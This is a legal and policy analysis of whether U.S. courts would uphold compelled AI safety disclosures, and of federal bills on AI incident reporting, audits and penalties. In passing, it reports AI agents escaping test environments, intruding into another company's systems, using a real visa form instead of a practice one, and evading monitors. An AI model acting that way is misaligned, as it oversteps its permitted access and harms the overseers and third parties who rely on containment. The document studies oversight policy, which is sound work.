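A 2022 California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the state attorney general twice a year. Each company had to say whether its terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and give any definitions. It also had to describe its policies on those subjects and count the posts it had flagged or removed. X Corp., which owns the platform X, challenged the law in court.

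The trial judge applied *Zauderer*, reasoning that the law only required companies to describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Milan Smith held that the reports probably weren't commercial speech because they would reveal a company's opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". When California called the law a transparency measure, Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He applied strict scrutiny and found that California could inform consumers in less intrusive ways, for example by having companies say whether they moderated certain categories without defining them. The ruling did not affect a separate duty to publish terms of service, and Smith accepted that existing terms and policies may be commercial speech.

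In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided the same year, the Ninth Circuit blocked another California law, which required online businesses to assess and report how their services might harm children. The state argued that the First Amendment didn't apply because the reports were confidential. The court disagreed and applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies give opinions about harmful content.

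### Ordinary reports to the government

These rulings left it unclear how courts should treat the routine reports that companies send to agencies. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), Judge Lucy Koh considered an Oregon law on expensive drugs that requires manufacturers to explain to a state agency any price increase of 10% or more in a year. The agency publishes the explanations but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release.

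The drug industry argued that every such report is compelled speech, so strict scrutiny applies unless the report counts as commercial speech. Oregon argued that strict scrutiny should apply only when a report forces a company to express a political or ideological view. Koh preferred Oregon's approach, noting that the industry's could threaten long-established reports such as the tax forms that charities file. But she didn't have to choose, because she classed the drug reports as commercial speech and found that the law passed intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting in part, thought that requiring a company to give its reasons for its prices called for strict scrutiny.

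Oregon's experience also suggests that the public may learn little from such a law. Manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and the state had published none of them by the time Koh ruled.

The industry has asked the Supreme Court to review Koh's decision, and in June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its views. The Court does this in only about a dozen cases a term, according to Morgan (2026), *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*. Morgan, a lawyer at a group that opposes the Oregon law, also describes a brief in which xAI argues that Koh's reasoning would let the government demand any information it thinks consumers might find interesting. Koh had said that curiosity alone isn't a good enough reason, and that Oregon wanted to help buyers negotiate lower prices. If the Supreme Court sided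 with the industry, even a confidential AI incident report could face strict scrutiny unless judges classed it as commercial speech.

### xAI's suit over training data

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including the data's sources, its rough size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that it said gave away no trade secrets.

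On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for central California refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land, he applied the rule that a law making a company speak directly to the public faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He found that the required summaries probably were commercial speech because they help people compare products they might use. Bernal said xAI's argument that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data strained credulity.

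Bernal didn't apply *Zauderer*, partly because the case had so little to do with misleading advertising. He applied intermediate scrutiny and said it was too early to tell whether AB 2013 demanded more than necessary. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". But to suspend the law, xAI had to show that it was likely to prevail.

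xAI also argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It hadn't identified any particular secret, and Bernal criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A developer that objected to publishing a specific test method might do better.

On appeal, xAI argues that the summaries aren't commercial speech because it has no economic reason to publish them, and that *Zauderer* covers only misleading advertising. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, replies that food companies have no economic reason to disclose saturated fat either. The nonprofit compares the summaries to an ingredient list and notes that xAI's lawyer made the same comparison when arguing that the data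 were trade secrets.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18. The judges seemed skeptical of xAI's challenge and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They hadn't published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A win for California would keep the law in force without settling whether it is constitutional. The court's choice of test may matter more to other AI laws than the result, because most factual disclosures about products survive under *Zauderer*, while intermediate scrutiny requires the state to show that it isn't requiring too much disclosure.

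### Five kinds of safety disclosure

The table compares a new disclosure statute with an order based on fraud or consumer protection law. It considers only free speech, so an order that would probably survive a free speech challenge can still exceed the agency's statutory powers. The predictions assume that the Supreme Court leaves Koh's ruling in place.

| Disclosure | Likely review | Firmer ground |
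|---|---|---|
| Confidential incident report | Lenient or intermediate | About equal |
| Published test results | Lenient or intermediate for a product on sale; perhaps strict for an internal model | An order if the results contradict a claim; otherwise a statute |
| Published safety plan | Probably intermediate | A statute |
| Company's own estimate of catastrophic risk | Perhaps strict | An order if the company has made claims about the risk; otherwise neither is secure |
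| Correction of a deceptive claim | Lenient | An order |

A confidential incident report resembles the reports of accidents and chemical spills that courts accept with little discussion. The First Amendment also rarely limits an investigative demand, unless the agency sent it to punish the recipient's speech. A statute could still be open to challenge if it requires opinions as well as facts. "An agent used an unapproved message channel on June 3" is a fact, but whether the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe is a judgment, and California's SB 53 requires the developer to make that judgment to determine whether it has to report. A law that required a report of every escape might be easier to defend because it would require fewer opinions, though it would also require more reports.

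Test results are facts about a product, so if a developer advertises that its agent resists hijacking, an order to publish the failure rate from its own tests comes close to what Ohio required of Zauderer. A statute could also cover developers that make no such claim, as AB 2013 does for training data, but a court applying intermediate scrutiny might object if the statute made them publish details that help attackers.

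An unreleased model is a harder case, since there is no sale for the results to inform, and a judge might decide that the results aren't commercial speech at all. The government could instead have developers report to an agency, which would then publish the results. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money reached the charity, but said the state could publish the fundraisers' financial reports instead.

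The precedents are mixed on whether a state can require a safety plan. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they manage dangers that the state has listed, and a developer could argue, as X did, that this forces it to restate its policies in the government's terms. California could answer that a safety plan describes how a company handles its own product, while X's reports concerned how to judge other people's political speech. Developers already publish such plans, and the brief for California in the training data case cites one that xAI issued on December 30, the day after it sued. An antifraud order can punish a company for misdescribing its plan, but an order to write and publish a new one would be harder to connect to any deception, so a statute is the better route.

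### Whether a risk estimate is opinion

The strongest free speech objection is to making a company disclose its own estimate of catastrophic risk. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes, so any figure depends on assumptions that experts dispute. Two developers with equally dangerous models might honestly report chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A company that had to publish such a number would be taking a position in a political argument about whether to build these systems. The glyphosate case suggests that a court might call the number controversial, and *NetChoice* suggests that a court might strike down the law even if the number went confidentially to a regulator.

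Supporters can reply that what a company has concluded is a fact, even if the conclusion is wrong. "Our March assessment put the chance at 1 in 100" is true if the assessment gave that figure. Koh reasoned similarly that a drugmaker can report which factors it considered in setting a price, as historical fact, without expressing an opinion. Companies already disclose judgments of this sort when they describe risks to investors and explain how they pay executives. A federal appeals court has applied *Zauderer* to an SEC rule that required companies to give reasons for buying back their own shares.

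*X Corp.* weakens this reply. The law in that case also required X to report only existing policies, but Smith thought that made little difference, since writing down a belief doesn't turn it into commercial speech. Supporters therefore also have to show that an estimate is about the company's product, not politics. That seems true of an estimate about a model customers can buy, but it is less certain when the model exists only in a laboratory.

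Litigation over California's climate laws may help to answer the question. One of the laws requires large companies to report publicly on the financial risks they face from climate change, which also means judging an uncertain and politically charged danger. A trial judge refused to block the laws in August 2025. According to Latham & Watkins, the judge accepted that some applications might violate the First Amendment, but held that the challengers had to show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the permissible ones. An AI developer might therefore fail to overturn a whole statute and still win an exemption from one of its questions.

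Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a disputed issue. On that advice, a law should ask a developer to summarize the assessments it has made, as SB 53 does, and should not require it to state a probability. A requirement to submit confidential summaries of existing assessments would probably survive a free speech challenge, but a requirement to publish a probability probably wouldn't, unless a court accepted that the government had no less intrusive way to learn about the danger.

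### Correcting a deceptive claim

An antifraud order is strongest where a company has already misled people. The maker of Listerine had advertised its mouthwash as a cold remedy since 1921, but the FTC found that it had no effect on colds and ordered the company to say so in its next $10 million of advertising. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977), but it removed the opening words "Contrary to prior advertising", which it thought would mainly humiliate the company.

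In the contradicted assurance case, where a developer told customers that its models were securely contained, the FTC could probably require a notice such as "In July, one of our agents left its test environment." A notice saying that the company can't be trusted would go too far. The FTC's proposed policy on steered AI outputs is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge because it would press companies to publish disclaimers based on a disputed theory about what consumers expect.

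Court-ordered corrections can also take a long time. A federal judge ordered tobacco companies in 2006 to publish statements about the dangers of smoking, after finding that they had deceived the public for decades. The companies appealed repeatedly, partly on free speech grounds, and the first statements did not appear until November 2017.

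## Federal bills and the choices in designing a reporting law

The surest way to make developers report on subjects they have never publicly discussed is for Congress to pass a statute requiring it. Members of both parties had proposed several such bills by early December 2026, but none had become law.

Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259–173 or better in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans, and President Trump could veto whatever passed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring's lawyers, in *Priorities And Prospects For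 AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), see bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models but think divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Seven proposals

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What developers would have to provide | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's draft statute | Published in 2025 | A public safety framework; for widely used chatbots, also a public description of intended behavior | FTC |
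| AI Systems Transparency Act | Announced in the Senate on September 24 | Public information on data collection, safeguards and measures against misuse | FTC |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | In a House committee since June 25 | Confidential reports of incidents and dangerous capabilities | Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Shared privately with members of Congress | Public safety plans and model reports, incident reports, outside evaluations | Commerce Department |
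| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House on July 23; revision outlined on November 19 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, outside audits | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff | Advanced models, for approval before release | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Access for government evaluators inside the company | A regulator in the Commerce Department |

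The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, is the only proposal devoted mainly to incidents. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, argues that it would give the government insight into dangerous models "without dictating how companies innovate" (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*).

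The FRONTIER Act has broader aims and would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan outlined a revised version in November but had not published its text a week later (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

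*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two more demanding proposals. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. All three proposals would let the government block dangerous models. A regulator with that power would learn a good deal about test results, but requiring approval at release would by itself do little about a model that escapes during testing.

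The Senate's AI Systems Transparency Act is sponsored by Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford, according to Gold (2026), *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. The bill would cover both closed and open-source models and require companies to update their disclosures when they release a new model or substantially change an old one, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*.

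Two of the drafts come from outside Congress. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, wrote a model statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). Anthropic wrote the other, which is known mainly through summaries such as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### Borrowing the FTC's powers

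Under Ball's draft, failing to publish a required document would itself count as an unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC wouldn't have to show that the omission had misled or hurt anybody. Congress often writes laws this way because it lets the FTC enforce a new duty with the investigative demands, lawsuits and orders it already has. In *Harvester*, the commissioners refused to treat a pure omission as deceptive, but that wouldn't block enforcement under the draft because the statute itself would require disclosure.

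Ball's draft would also let the FTC write rules under the ordinary procedure for federal agencies, which mainly requires publishing a proposal and considering comments. The commission would avoid the extra hearings and findings that have slowed its consumer protection rulemaking.

Penalties are the weak point. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a House bill described in FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*, would have the FTC require public information about training data and testing. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the bill relies on the commission's existing powers and creates no new penalties. Whether a company can be fined for a first violation can depend on a few words in the statute. If Congress treats a violation of the statute as a violation of an FTC rule, the FTC can seek a fine for a first knowing violation. Ball's draft treats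 a violation only as an unfair or deceptive practice under section 5, which usually carries no penalty the first time. But the draft also lists civil penalties among the FTC's remedies, so a court would have to decide how the two provisions fit together.

The Commerce Department has more technical knowledge. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has already tested developers' safeguards, including versions the public can't see. But a commerce secretary created the center without a statute, and a successor could presumably close it. The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have written the center into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

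Companies may also prefer Commerce for political reasons. Former FTC technologist Neil Chilson says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that they may welcome a federal standard but distrust the FTC's approach to rulemaking, especially while critics accuse it of politicization. But the president can fire a commerce secretary at will, so a company that feared political enforcement would gain little from having Commerce in charge instead. Commerce also promotes American exports, which could make it reluctant to embarrass a leading exporter.

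### Which developers to cover

With a test based on money, a company can know in advance whether the law applies to it. Ball would cover developers that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over the previous three years, an average of about $333 million a year. Anthropic's framework for its bill, as Baker Botts summarizes it, would cover companies training very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Because both include a spending test, either could cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which California's revenue test would miss.

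Moran would instead have the Commerce Department set thresholds based on "capability or other" measures. A model's danger depends on what it can do, and a company that found a cheaper way to train might build a very dangerous model while staying below any spending limit. But a developer may have to test a model to discover a capability, and the tests can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. Nobody would have any duty under the bill until Commerce set the thresholds, which it would have 180 days to do.

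Combining a spending test with a power to add companies by name would probably work better than using either alone. The largest developers would know from the first day that they had to report, and the government could still require reports from a small company that built something dangerous.

### What triggers a report

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA uses the term "control incident", which Congress could adopt as a trigger for reporting. The term covers agents that compromise their operator's controls, even if nobody outside is affected. Hoefer explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, and one event can be both.

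The definition excludes events caused mainly by an adversary, such as someone who hides malicious instructions in a web page that an agent reads. The visa applications would probably count, because Anthropic told the model to use a practice form and the model went to the real one.

Moran's bill has a similarly broad trigger. A developer would have to report behavior showing that a model was attempting to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorized access. The attempt would not need to succeed or cause harm. The developer would have seven days to report from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that the behavior occurred, and less time if there was an imminent risk of serious harm.

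Moran's bill defines a near miss more narrowly than the federal definition, which requires only a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The bill covers serious events that were reasonably likely to happen but were prevented by luck or by someone outside the company. Suppose a developer's test environment has an open connection to a power company's network, and the agents happen not to use it. That could be a near miss under either definition. If the developer's own routine check found and closed the connection first, Moran's clause wouldn't apply, but the federal definition still might. Leaving out such cases would save a lot of paperwork, but it would also deprive the government of evidence about which safeguards work, one of the main things Hoefer hopes near-miss reports will provide.

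GovAI, an AI governance think tank, has recommended extending reporting to near misses and encouraging companies to report early and candidly. The best objection is that regulators would receive too many reports. A developer that ran 10 million agent sessions a year, with 100 escapes per million, would have to report 1,000 escapes, or about 19 a week. Regulators might stop reading the reports closely, as NHTSA's staff seem to have done with carmakers' data. Congress could require prompt notice of serious events and a quarterly summary of the rest, much as NHTSA now does for crashes of driverless cars.

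Moran would also require developers to report capabilities, even if nothing has gone wrong. One clause covers a model that could materially speed up cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure at a scale that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Today's leading models may well meet that description before release, so Commerce could expect a report on almost every one. Those reports would be useful, but requiring a fixed report for each new model would be simpler than making developers judge when a capability is serious enough to report.

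The exception for tests could decide whether a law covers cases like those of 2026. Moran's proposal exempts behavior only if an evaluation designed to elicit it was the sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behavior did not indicate how the model would act once deployed. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, has a much wider exception. According to Broadband Breakfast, it counts incidents only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve systems offered to third parties. The intrusion began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill would not have required a report of it.

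### Who receives reports and what the public sees

Moran's bill would send reports to the commerce secretary. The secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise. The reports would be exempt from federal and state public records laws. The secretary could share them with other agencies, but neither the public nor the victims of an incident would have a right to see them. A company in Hugging Face's position would get a warning only if Commerce or the developer chose to give one.

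The AI Systems Transparency Act takes the opposite approach and would have companies inform the public directly (Walter, 2026, *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation*). Customers could compare products, and journalists could check a company's statements. But standing descriptions of safeguards would probably not reveal that an agent had escaped last week, and companies would write them knowing that competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers would read them.

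Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a combination. They want developers to publish short summaries about the models used inside the company, and to give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. California, New York and the EU's voluntary code already call for some reporting on internal use, but none specifies what information a developer should give. Charnock and colleagues fill that gap with questions in four areas:

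- *Capabilities.* How do the internal models score on tests of AI research skill, and what share of the company's internal computing do they use?
- *Usage.* For how long do they work without a human steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- *Safety measures.* Has the company deliberately tried to get a model to fool its monitors?
- *Governance.* Which uses are forbidden, and who has access?

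These questions would have been useful before the summer of 2026, because answering them would have required a company to find out what its agents were doing. Charnock and colleagues concede that publishing some answers carries risks. If a developer announced that it had moved much of its computing to internal research, rivals might feel pressure to do the same. They suggest that developers give such figures only to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed its own framework, which would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

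### Whether reports can become evidence

A good incident report explains what failed, when engineers found out, and which safeguards fell short. A prosecutor or an investor's lawyer would want the same information. Hoefer sees this as a conflict between candor and liability, and Congress has to decide how to resolve it.

Moran would give reports strong protection. Courts couldn't admit a report, or material created solely to prepare one, as evidence against the developer that filed it, and opponents couldn't obtain either in a lawsuit. Federal, state and local governments couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting law. Agencies could still use it to respond to a danger. The developer would still be liable for the incident if someone proved the case with independently obtained evidence.

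The argument for this protection also persuaded Congress to shield companies that report cyberattacks. Without protection, lawyers would write the reports, and the government would learn less. But the cyberattack law protects victims, while under Moran's bill the company that files may be the one whose model caused the damage. The people harmed would then lose access to the best summary of what happened.

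The word "independently" could also cause trouble. Suppose the FTC read a report, then demanded the developer's logs and found that the developer had lied to customers. The developer would argue that the FTC had obtained the logs only because of the report. If a court agreed, filing a report might protect a company from a fraud case it would otherwise have lost. Congress could avoid this by barring the report itself as evidence but expressly allowing agencies to follow up on what they learn from it.

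The ROOT CAUSE Act would separate learning from punishment in another way. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the bill would create a board with no enforcement powers to investigate major cyber incidents, including AI attacks, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings. An investigation could take months, so it would not replace an early report.

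### Penalties

Commerce could fine a developer up to $2 million for breaking Moran's reporting rules, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offense. A developer that hid an escape for a year could therefore owe up to $730 million, about 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its recent rate. Because the potential fine grows each day, a company that has hidden an event has a reason to come forward. The daily fines could also encourage companies to report trivial events out of caution, although Commerce would have to consider culpability and good-faith efforts to comply.

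Other proposals put more weight on the power to stop a model. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend the model, according to Baker Botts. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from hasty or political decisions. The clause would also suit Anthropic, since the administration used export controls against it in June. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown itself and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

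### Whistleblowers and outside auditors

A developer could break any of these laws by filing nothing, and often only its employees would know. Moran's bill has no whistleblower provision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July version of that bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Anthropic's draft would protect whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill, would protect employees from retaliation. Its supporters argue that employees have firsthand knowledge of dangerous practices (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025). A separate whistleblower law could also cover dangers that no reporting statute defines. Developers worry that whistleblowers could reveal trade secrets, but Congress could protect only disclosures made to the government.

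Auditors could find problems that no employee had noticed or dared to report. According to ArcaMax, the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have made large developers hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to check their compliance twice a year, with the results going to CAISI. In Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours. The government would then have a source of warnings other than the developer's own filing.

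In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 20 organizations and five individuals urged the Senate on September 16, 2026, to require independent audits. They argued that developers had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which also supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

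The main weakness of private auditors is that the developer usually chooses and pays them, so an auditor that finds too much may lose a client. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to review covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. The reviews would examine models headed for release, but an auditor could check every month whether agents were escaping inside the company.

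### Whether to override state laws

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors had narrowed the broader June draft to preserve states' authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Her November outline would limit states less, preserving state laws that protect people more and overriding weaker ones. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling.

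Companies make a reasonable case for a single rule. A developer that discovered an escape might have seven days to report it to Commerce, 72 hours to report it to New York and 15 days to report it to California, with a different definition of a reportable incident in each place. Engineers could spend the first days after an incident working out which forms to file.

The case for a federal floor is that Congress rarely revisits a subject quickly. If a federal law missed an important kind of incident, New York's office could require reports of it, unless Congress had taken that power away. Ball's draft, for example, would bar states for three years from enforcing new disclosure mandates on how developers build, test or release models. That would probably suspend California's 15-day incident-reporting requirement, and the draft has no federal equivalent. Anthropic's draft would also override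 some state laws on incident reporting, but it includes a federal report.

### The silent near miss under two proposals

Suppose a developer covered by both Moran's bill and Ball's draft runs a test in which its agents escape their environment without hurting anyone. The company has never said anything about containment.

Under Moran's bill, the company would have to tell Commerce within seven days if the agents had tried to get around safeguards or obtain unauthorized access. It would be exempt only if the test was designed to make them escape and the exception's other conditions were met. Commerce would then have 30 days to inform the congressional leaders, or 48 hours if the danger was continuing. The public would probably hear nothing, and investors couldn't use the report in court.

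In 2026, OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, so a report would have been due by July 12, while its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. If the employees who noticed forbidden internet access in late May already had enough information to reasonably believe it was reportable, the deadline would have fallen in early June, about a month before the intrusion.

Ball's draft would require the company to publish a framework explaining how it handles loss of control, whom it would notify of an incident and how soon. But the company would have no direct duty to report this escape. The draft counts deception of the developer as a critical incident only if it happens outside an evaluation, and loss of control only if it causes death, injury or property loss. Those definitions affect only what the framework must cover, and the company would set its own reporting deadlines.

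Ball's draft also requires a developer to publish its framework but does not expressly require the developer to follow it. If the company had promised to report every escape and then hid this one, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case. But if the company had chosen to promise to report only incidents that caused harm, it could lawfully keep this one secret.

### Objections to any reporting statute

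Critics of a statute usually object first to its cost. Filing reports would be cheap for companies of this size. Even $10 million a year would be about 0.06% of what Anthropic took in during a single quarter. Monitoring millions of agent sessions closely enough to know what to report would cost far more. But a developer that doesn't already do this has an existing problem, which the reporting law would expose.

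A more serious worry is that regulation protects the companies that can afford to comply. Anthropic's support for a bill it wrote itself raises that suspicion, as does the requirement in Moran's bill that Commerce consult developers before choosing thresholds. High thresholds would spare most start-ups, although Moran's bill could still cover a small company that modified an existing model enough to make it cross a threshold. Someone who makes an openly available model expert at hacking probably should have to tell the government. Compulsory audits may be the greater risk to competition, since a small developer would have to pay for much the same inspection as a large one.

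Reports could also reveal dangerous details. A description of how an agent defeated its monitors might help a criminal, and Charnock and colleagues add that misaligned models could use information about safeguards to evade them. Publishing only summaries reduces both risks but doesn't remove them, because the government would still hold a database of every developer's known weaknesses, which would attract foreign spies. Congress could keep the most sensitive technical details at the company, where government inspectors could read them.

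The hardest objection to answer is that Congress may freeze the wrong definitions into law. The Kill Switch Act's exception for structured testing would have looked sensible a few months before agents escaped from a structured test. To avoid this problem, Moran's bill would let the commerce secretary add new kinds of incident by rule, and Ball's proposal would let the FTC refine some of its terms. But relying on rules could cause the kind of delay that has kept the cyberattack reporting law from taking effect since 2022, unless Congress also wrote a basic duty that took effect without any rule.

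Another bill, H.R. 9333, would start with a voluntary program for NIST to collect reports of AI flaws and develop common definitions (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*). Congress could then draft a compulsory law using terms that companies had already tried. While reporting was voluntary, the developers with the most embarrassing incidents would have the least reason to take part.
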